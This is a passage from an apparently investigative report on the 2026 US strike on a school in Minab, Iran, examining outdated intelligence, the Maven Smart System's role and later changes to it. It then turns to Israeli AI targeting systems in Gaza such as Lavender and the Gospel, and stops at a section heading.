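The DIA's priorities contributed to the neglect. The New York Times noted that Iran's navy had not been one of them because the agency concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. Tenet had made a similar admission about Yugoslavia in 1999. Targeting specialists were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find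 people to fill the jobs.

### The warnings before the war

The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, and The Washington Post could not determine whether the school was among those additions. A former senior defense official told the newspaper it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. The 2019 note and the later reviews also suggest that the entry was old. Much of the target information came from Israel, but Israel's military found no connection between its work and the strike, and two Israeli officials told the newspaper that nobody had discussed this target with the Israeli military beforehand.

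As war approached, analysts could not finish updating thousands of records. Yuan, drawing on CNN's reporting, writes that senior Pentagon officials pressed subordinates to deliver targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts started with the targets they considered most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, many of which could move. Fixed sites had lower priority, and nobody updated the record of the base next to the school.

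Checking mobile targets before fixed sites makes sense when analysts' time is limited, because a mobile launcher's location may be useless within hours, while most buildings keep the same use for years. It makes less sense when the fixed sites are also due to be attacked on the first day. Those attacks could often have waited until analysts had checked the records. Commanders might answer that they needed to hit Iran's navy before it could interfere with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, about 16 miles from Minab. That is a reason to attack the base promptly, but also to check its record sooner.

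According to CNN, the databases that planners used to develop targets contained warnings that the intelligence on certain targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (as quoted by Common Dreams). Adding a target to a strike list required a senior officer's approval. CNN's three anonymous sources all said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the targets. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and thought the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school. None of the published accounts names the commanders.

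These warnings contained less information than the 2019 note. They applied to many Iranian targets and indicated only that the records were old, whereas the note identified one site as a probable school. A commander who saw hundreds of identical warnings would have had no way to tell which one applied to a school. But the remedy for every warning was to look at the site again, and the December 2025 image was available to anyone who did.

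It is also unclear whether the usual checks took place. No account shows whether the bypassed warnings came from the currency requirement, which limits how old information about listed targets can be. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether that review included target vetting, which the rules leave optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have had updated vetting because of the speed and scale of the operation.

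Full vetting would have been hard. Even at the expedited pace of 48 hours for a batch of about twenty, the agencies would have needed about 100 days to vet a thousand targets one batch at a time, so they would have had to work on many batches at once.

A quick look at recent imagery takes much less time than full vetting. Assuming ten minutes per site, a thousand sites would take about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours each for a team of twenty. Three thousand sites would take the same team about 25 hours each. Reviewers had missed the school before, so a quick look might have missed it again. Still, planners seem to have had an option between full vetting and no fresh look at all.

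The pace of the opening strikes left little time for late corrections. According to an analysis by Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, cited by AP, the campaign hit more sites in its first days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns did in theirs, including the one in Gaza. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, an average of about 460 a day. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare and rank targets, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused this error.

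### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths. CNN's sources, as Harici reports them, said that Central Command's team of ten civilian-harm specialists had shrunk to one full-time employee before the war, and that the remaining staff did what they could without adequate resources.

Hegseth also slashed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024 and ran its branch for assessing civilian harm, told AP that the cut ended the center's work on updating no-strike lists. Bryant, one of the few insiders to speak under his own name, also said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there.

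An anonymous former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from the staff cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is the view of critics who had left the Pentagon. The investigators' findings, as far as the press has reported them, concern old data, unconnected systems and missed updates. The error also predated the cuts. The wall went up around 2015, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019, before the center existed.

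However, the cuts could have removed a late chance to catch the error. A search by category code would miss a school with a military code, but specialists who check maps, local websites and school directories might find it. No published account establishes whether the Minab school was on the list, or whether Central Command's original team of ten would have had time to check such a low-priority target.

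### What happened on 28 February

News of bombs falling on Tehran came at about 9:40 in the morning, and teachers called parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closed. Hundreds of pupils were in the building when the news arrived, and some were still waiting when the missiles hit.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. A satellite image taken roughly 15 minutes earlier shows the compound intact. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was standing outside when the first explosion knocked him over. He spoke in the presence of a local media organization with government ties. The two times cannot both be right for the same explosion, and the published evidence does not resolve the difference.

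Nobody outside the military knows how many missiles hit the school. Karyanipak heard one blast, then two more within five or ten seconds, and recalled three or four large explosions in all. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters through the school and the base. AP counted at least five damaged buildings in the compound but could not verify how many weapons struck the school itself. *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), an earlier NPR report, described a pattern in commercial images that suggested a precision attack on the whole complex, possibly based on old information.

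The weapon is better established. Eight munitions experts who examined a video for The Washington Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel is among the few countries that have Tomahawks, although President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired it. The video does not show the missile that hit the school, but it is strong evidence of who attacked the compound at that time, and the preliminary military findings support the same conclusion.

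Death counts vary partly because Iran cut internet access and kept most foreign reporters out. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) gives a breakdown of the dead from Iranian state media that adds up to more than the total AP took from the same media.

| Who counted | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, through a resident who spoke to AP | 28 February | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
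| Iranian state media, in AP | 1 March | About 150 |
| Iranian state media, in AP | Soon afterward | 168 in total |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | March | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | 11 March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Airwars, in AP | By 2 July | 157 identified by name, and at most 168 |

The most important discrepancy between accounts is whether 168 is the total number of deaths or the number of children killed. Airwars' figures support the first reading. Its researchers spent months checking open sources and identified 123 children among the dead, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. This is the firmest count because every death in it is linked to a name, and it agrees with the senators' figure of about 120 children. Airwars also estimates that between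 95 and 111 people were injured.

### The dispute over feasible precautions

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so an honest mistake does not automatically break the rule. Human Rights Watch considers the use of outdated data a failure to take all feasible precautions and has called for a war crimes investigation. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to attack based on such old intelligence "inexcusable". The Asser Institute found no sign that the building was in military use at the time. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When The Washington Post asked about the claim, his office only referred the newspaper back to his remarks.

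Commanders' best defense is that they had thousands of targets and little time. That defense is weaker for a fixed building hit on the first day of a war the attacker had spent weeks planning than for a threat that appears mid-battle. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, commanders also knew that the information needed checking. Whether anyone committed a war crime is a separate question that depends on what particular people knew and intended. In the Kunduz case, the US military ruled out a war crime for lack of intent. Human rights lawyers may object that recklessness should be enough, and their argument would be stronger here than in Kunduz if someone chose to override explicit warnings.

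### The unpublished investigation

Analysts complete a battle damage assessment in three stages, and they finished the first two, which establish what the weapons hit, within a week. Sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that these stages indicated the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a separate investigation had made a preliminary finding that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Reuters' Ali and Stewart (2026) cited two sources of their own in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials who confirmed American responsibility. Some of these anonymous officials may be the same people.

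By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA usually examines all the imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that this was unprecedented for such a notable strike. One of them attributed it to damage control. A DIA assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave a different reason, that the incident needed an inquiry independent of agencies that might have had a role in it.

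The official has a point, since the DIA supplied the label and would have been examining its own work. But the independent investigators could have used the DIA's review as evidence in their own inquiry. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also kept what investigators had learned from interviews secret from all but a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to look for other stale records.

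A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and submitted an initial version in April. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A US official later attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. By contrast, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and explained its operations in less than a month.

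Trump has not accepted the preliminary finding. In March he blamed Iran, and in late June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

Pressure to publish came mainly from Democrats. The 25 senators asked to receive the complete investigation, a public version and a plan to prevent a repetition, all by 20 July, and Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for his own questions. But Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. On 15 October Bloomberg learned that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after November's congressional elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report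 on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

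## The Maven Smart System: what it did with old records and what was changed afterward

The US military used the Maven Smart System to prepare its strikes on Iran. The system is a Palantir platform that shows intelligence, targets and available weapons on one map. Officials and commentators disagree about the system's role in the strike on the Minab school. It combines image recognition, ordinary database software and language models, and each handles old records differently.

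### How the platform works

Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the platform, began in 2017 with software for detecting objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the first models could recognize cars and people but made little difference because staff still shared information on whiteboards, slides and paper. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported that he concluded the real problem was workflow. Palantir's platform addresses that problem by shortening the process between detection and strike. The intelligence agencies remained responsible for the separate job of keeping building records up to date.

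The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The platform can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts used to consult on separate systems. When an image-recognition model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it on the screen. The user can select the target, compare nearby aircraft and other weapons, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

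The platform ranks the weapons that could hit a given target, using criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. It also ranks the targets themselves. While planners prepared for the war, it suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. Neither ranking shows whether a building is still used as recorded.

Adding the age of a record to the ranking would help less than one might expect. Suppose planners give each target a military value and multiply it by the chance that its record is still right. If 1% of records go wrong each year, a site worth 80 points that someone last observed seven years ago scores

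80 × e^(−0.07) ≈ 74.6.

A 70-point site observed a year ago scores 70 × e^(−0.01) ≈ 69.3, so the older record still ranks higher. A 7% chance of error lowers the score by only 7%, even though the error could mean hitting a school. A fixed age limit works better because it excludes any site past the limit, however valuable it seems, until someone looks at it again.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If gathering took no time, they could handle about 33 times as many targets with the same attention to each, or examine the same number far more closely.

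Commanders decide how to use the time saved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### New objects and old buildings

Image recognition matters mainly for finding targets like a missile launcher that arrived this morning, and less for striking a building that has been in a database for decades. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% of the time in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and because they concern vehicles, they don't show how likely a model is to mistake a school for a barracks.

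Former military leaders told Semafor that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. They said the military's AI is designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven can also suggest fixed sites by cross-referencing public information with classified sources, probably including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases.

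The software can make a suggestion of that kind without any new observation, by finding an existing entry, placing it on the map and ranking it. A planner might then mistake an old entry for a new detection unless the map also shows when someone last observed the site.

CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people can check the labels its models put on images. That argument is reasonable for new detections, but it doesn't apply to a label that an analyst typed into a database years ago, which can reach the planner without any model having examined the building.

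### What the language models do

Palantir later added large language models to the platform. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its Claude model became part of Maven. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, analyze uploaded documents and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can also take in thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

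Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and simplifies the operator's work, and reports that it does not itself recommend targets. Semafor says it scans and summarizes documents. Even in that role, it could affect what planners choose, for example by omitting a source's age from a summary. No published account shows that this happened with Minab.

At least one language model besides Claude was involved in the war. In June 2026 Stanley's office told a court that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows. The military used those workflows to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Just Security reported. The statement does not connect Grok with Minab, but it means that examining Claude alone cannot establish what role AI played there.

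### Decisions that stay with people

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. A three-star commander usually approves them, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it.

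The distinction is important for autonomous weapons, but it settles little about Minab. A commander who makes the final decision based on a wrong label still hits the school. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Approval protects people only if the approver sees information that could contradict the recommendation. An approver who sees only the label that led the software to suggest the site adds no more protection than the copied databases did in Belgrade.

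### The dispute over Maven's part in Minab

The first officials to speak mostly doubted that AI had caused the error, as they told The New York Times in March. A former senior defense official also cautioned The Washington Post against concluding that Maven was involved, since the site had probably been on a target list for years. A week later, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who build the lists. They told Semafor that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

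This is good evidence about where the wrong label came from, but weaker evidence about what Maven did with it, because several of Semafor's sources were describing the usual procedure, not this strike.

Later reports connect the software more closely to the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relayed claims that Maven had adopted the database's wrong classification. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, who described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

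*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The claim about overreliance also comes from Bloomberg, so the two claims do not confirm each other. Both still deserve more weight than the doubts from March, when the inquiry had barely begun.

"Overreliance" could describe more than one mistake. Planners may have trusted a recommendation because the system drew on so many sources. They may also have failed to check for outdated records because they assumed, understandably, that the system would flag them. Software can show two sources on the same map without checking whether they contradict each other.

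Anyone who saw the warnings CNN's sources described could not have made that assumption, because they stated that the intelligence was old. Both accounts could be right if the planners who relied on Maven were not the commanders who bypassed the warnings.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

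Amodei's answer is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved, because he may not have known. The military used the model on classified networks, and Anthropic's lawyers had relied on press reports when they told a court in March that the military had attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools.

David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said in October that he too believes a person made the final decision, which would fit the rules. EconoTimes also reported that a UN mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding makes it more important to establish what that person knew.

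Most of these positions can be true together. Analysts could have left a wrong label in the database, Maven could have used it to recommend the site, staff could have trusted the recommendation, and a commander could have approved it. Amodei could still not know whether anyone used Claude. Soon after the strike, Lawfare similarly argued that the problem lay with the Defense Department and not with whether AI was involved.

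This account conflicts only with the stronger claims about AI's role. Semafor's headline, which attributed the strike to humans and "not AI", is misleading if Maven recommended the school. It is equally misleading to say that AI mistook a school for a base if the label was already wrong before planners used Maven. Investigators could learn how much the label mattered by rerunning Maven with a corrected entry.

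Maven may also have contributed by making the campaign faster. CSIS estimates that the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times what the military could have managed before Maven. If planners had been limited to about 100 targets, they might not have reached a low-priority building that morning. But they might still have put the naval base among the first 100 because it was near the Strait of Hormuz.

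Defense One concludes that Maven let the process move faster than people could check its steps. The rush before the war supports this, but reviewers had also missed the school in earlier years, when they had more time.

### Whether software could have caught the error

Semafor said AI would be unlikely to make the mistake, and argued that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. Image comparison could probably have detected the new wall, entrances and sports field, but it would also flag many military sites with similar changes.

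A calculation with invented rates shows whether the extra flags would be manageable. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 fixed sites have passed into civilian use. The program flags 90% of those 30 and 10% of the other 2,970. It therefore produces

27 + 297 = 324 flags,

of which one in 12 is a real case. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes 54 hours, compared with 500 hours to look at every site. If the program wrongly flags 30% of the unchanged sites, the total rises to 918 flags and 153 hours. A team of twenty could do even that in a day. Three of the 30 converted sites would still get through, but a reviewer would at least know what had changed at each flagged site.

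Public sources could also have helped. Semafor, citing Reuters, noted that even Iranian business listings included the school. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts favor an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. The check would need the school's location and not just its name, because other Iranian schools share the name. A school on the map is a reason to stop, but the absence of one doesn't show that a building is military, especially in a country whose maps may be incomplete.

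The usual procedure left little chance for image comparison to help. According to Semafor's sources, human reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any with anomalies for computer analysis, which can compare old and new images. The software therefore examines only sites that a reviewer already doubts. Running the comparison on every fixed site first and sending the flagged ones to reviewers would avoid this problem. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

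Semafor is probably right that AI could have found the school, but less clearly right that finding it would have been enough to save it. The American analyst had already found it in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets. A detection by software would have saved the school only if those people had seen it and acted on it.

### What changed after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform after the strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, published on 22 September 2026 by The Yeshiva World, a Jewish news site. The article is a secondhand account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting and names no official as the source for the individual changes, so the details are less certain than those in a published Pentagon document would be.

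Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information so analysts can see more of the civilian activity around a target. It has also strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

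These changes address much of what went wrong at Minab. A search of open-source information could have found the school's website, and a check for inconsistencies could have compared it with the military label. Reassessing the underlying intelligence might also have uncovered the 2019 note, but only if Maven can now search the tool where the analyst wrote it. The refreshed reviews will help if they require analysts to examine the site again, not just reread the file.

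Commanders can presumably still override a flag, as they reportedly overrode the earlier warnings. But a specific flag, such as "there is a playground here", is harder to justify ignoring than a general one, such as "this information is old". Requiring anyone who overrides a flag to record their name and reason would also help, but the account of the changes does not mention such a rule.

Flags also create work for people, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who specialized in protecting civilians. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July that the department had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant can sort flags, but someone who knows the place still has to decide what an ambiguous building is.

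Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases on its own. Suppose it flags the clinic still coded as an ammunition store, and an analyst takes the building off the target list for the next strike, but the database entry keeps its military code. A year later, another headquarters builds a target list from the same database, and the clinic is on it. If Maven flags it again, the analysts there have to repeat the work. Staff who use other software may never see the flag.

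According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the platform has more than 100,000 users, so many people can see the same wrong entry before anyone corrects it.

The limit is useful because it keeps Maven's own misreadings out of the official record. The military could keep the limit and still correct errors if each confirmed flag sent a change request to the office that controls the entry. The flag would stay attached to the target until the office answered.

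### The lack of a measured result

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published any test of the "dozens" of changes, and their number does not show how much effect they had. The Yeshiva World reported that some defense officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence could lead to deadly errors.

The closest thing to a measured result concerns a much earlier version of the software. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars of the military's early use of AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after its introduction, but the increase could have had other causes, such as more frequent strikes, so it does not show that the software caused it. The finding counts against the assumption that adding AI makes targeting safer, but it cannot show whether the flags introduced in 2026 work.

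The military could test those flags without waiting for another war. Staff could plant records of known schools and clinics in a copy of the database, give them military codes and count how many Maven flags. The test would need to be fairly large. If the software caught all of 50 planted records, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a system that misses 6% of cases has roughly a 5% chance of catching 50 in a row:

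0.94^50 ≈ 0.045.

With 300 planted records and no misses, the limit would be about 1% by the same reasoning. Staff would also have to count false flags, since a system that flagged every building would pass the test but be useless.

Such a test would cover only the software. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterward, not that a machine rather than a person gave it. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. The changes to Maven suggest that the Pentagon has begun to ask for such features. To learn whether the changes work in practice, it would have to record how often a flag led someone to remove a target, and review the flagged sites it struck anyway.

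## Target-generation systems in Gaza: labels on people, buildings and documents

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. In the war that followed, the Israeli military used software to propose targets in Gaza faster than analysts could find them. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the software produced many of the labels by scoring residents as likely militants and linking them to telephones and houses, whereas at Minab the wrong label was already in a database when planners began their work.

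Nearly all of those officers spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and its *'Lavender'* (2024) drew on six officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the six officers' accounts with The Guardian, so the newspaper's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation. The Associated Press interviewed six current and former members of the military, some of whom may also have spoken to +972. Human Rights Watch (2024) relied partly on press reports, but also on an officer's lecture, a commander's book and data that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake.

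### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, processes surveillance data and recommends buildings and other structures to attack, including the homes of suspected Hamas members. Little is public about how it does this. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief of staff, said that the military had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based targeting center produced 100 a day in 2021. In 2023, the military used up much of its prewar database of vetted targets within days, according to The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald found that the Gospel could then quickly supply hundreds more.

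The Israeli military acknowledges using the Gospel. It told reporters that the tool improves intelligence and helps reduce civilian casualties. Critics in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called that claim unproven. One member of the targeting center told +972 Magazine that staff worked through a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

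Lavender reportedly gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. An officer who used it told the Associated Press that the score draws on family ties, intercepted calls and other intelligence. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a similar system and suggested further clues, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

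A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts an officer when a target seems to have arrived home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. Officers said the military preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there, and that their families were usually with them. The military denies that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

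### "Simply a database"

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the description of Lavender. In a reply to the Guardian, they called it "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. They denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The denial that AI is involved is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. The officer said that staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its technology. The lecture is stronger evidence than the anonymous interviews because the speaker described the unit's own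 work, months before the war made the subject controversial.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. It describes a system in which a person defines the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software finds people who fit and adds their profiles to a display. One official could reasonably call this a database and another call it AI, but either way it sorts residents by whether they are likely to be members.

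The dispute about human review is more serious. The IDF's reply describes what its directives require. The six officers, describing their work in the first weeks of the war, said nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind a junior target. These accounts can both be accurate if commanders relaxed the directives or officers ignored them. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

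### Who counted as a militant

According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the lecture uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers start with a list of people they believe to be militants and add a much larger group of unclassified people, most of them civilians. The program finds traits that are common on the list and rarer elsewhere, then raises the score of anyone in the larger group who has those traits. Engineers don't need a list of confirmed civilians, which saves a great deal of work, but without one they can't use the training data to count false alarms.

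A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers. Mislabeled records like these can do more damage than a wrong entry in a list of buildings. A clinic coded as an ammunition store puts one clinic at risk, but if engineers label a rescue worker as a militant, the program may raise the scores of colleagues with similar call patterns who were never labeled. Deleting the false label would not help those colleagues until someone retrained the program and recalculated the scores.

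This claim about the training data comes from one person. The Guardian's report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, noted that the published accounts gave no details of the kinds of data used. But other officers described results that fit the claim, saying Lavender had wrongly flagged police officers, civil defense workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. added that staff sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the system then flagged many police officers and civil defense workers.

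Such labels would be wrong even by the military's own standard. In its reply, the IDF lists two kinds of lawful target: members of an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in fighting. A job in a Hamas-run ministry is not enough to put someone in either category. The list of known militants can also contain stale records of people who left Hamas years ago.

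### Telephones that changed hands

Both Lavender and the tracking tool depend on information about who uses each phone. This information went out of date quickly in Gaza, where people lost their phones or gave them to friends and relatives. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way. A target would hand his phone to a son, an older brother or an unrelated man, and the military would bomb the new user at home with his family.

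Officers said the only identity check for suspected junior militants was to make sure that the target was a man, often by listening to the voice. They assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The check could catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a son, so it offered little protection against the mistake that B. considered most common.

The war may have raised people's scores as well. The Unit 8200 commander's book treats frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy. If Lavender used those signs, people fleeing the bombing would have received higher scores just as the records of who held which phone became less reliable.

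The military has responded in general terms that its database cross-references sources to keep information about militants up to date. Officers probably had some way to do this for telephones. Unit 8200 stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud and could play them back, according to Guardian reporting summarized by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. An analyst could have compared the voice of a phone's current user with the voice on earlier calls, although this takes longer than recognizing that a voice is male.

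### Locations that were hours old

One officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was absent, according to the +972 investigation as reprinted by Green Social Thought. The New York Times also found that the military sometimes attacked several hours after last locating a target.

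The location was correct in the evening and stale by the time of the strike. The formula for buildings that change use applies here too, with hours in place of years. If people leave home at an invented rate of 5% an hour, the chance that a target has gone is about 5% after one hour. After seven hours it is

1 − e^(−0.05 × 7) ≈ 30%.

The first location may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch considers neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough by itself to direct a precision attack. A soldier told the Associated Press that AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere, and that people must confirm who is inside before a strike.

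The IDF argues that commanders must judge a strike by the information available beforehand, not by its results. That defense is fair if they could not have learned more, but weaker if officers could have rechecked the target's location. One of +972's sources said officers sometimes rechecked it and sometimes assumed the man was still there.

### Who else was in the house

Officers also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time finding out who was in a house. In 2023, +972's sources said, software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who seemed to have left. The military estimated that share by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, as Just Security explains. If half the residents seemed to have left, the software counted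 five people in a house where ten had lived.

Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong for every house. Suppose that 1,000 people live in 100 houses, ten in each, and half of them flee. The program assigns five people to every house. If the remaining 500 are sheltering in 25 of the houses, 20 in each, the other 75 are empty. Under a limit of five civilians per strike, which B. said applied for a time, officers could approve an attack on any of the 25 crowded houses. One source remembered bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

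The figures used in the calculation were doubtful too. Gaza had lost most of its electricity, so many people could not charge their phones. If the program treated an inactive phone as a sign that its owner had left, it would have counted too few people. The data that Human Rights Watch found online divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military had used the data, although the data resembled press descriptions of the system for monitoring evacuation.

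The military says it uses various methods to make the most accurate estimate possible in the circumstances, and that it assesses each strike individually. A brigadier general conceded to The New York Times that the evacuation system was not perfect but said it gave commanders the information they needed to decide.

### A rocket grip and an exam list

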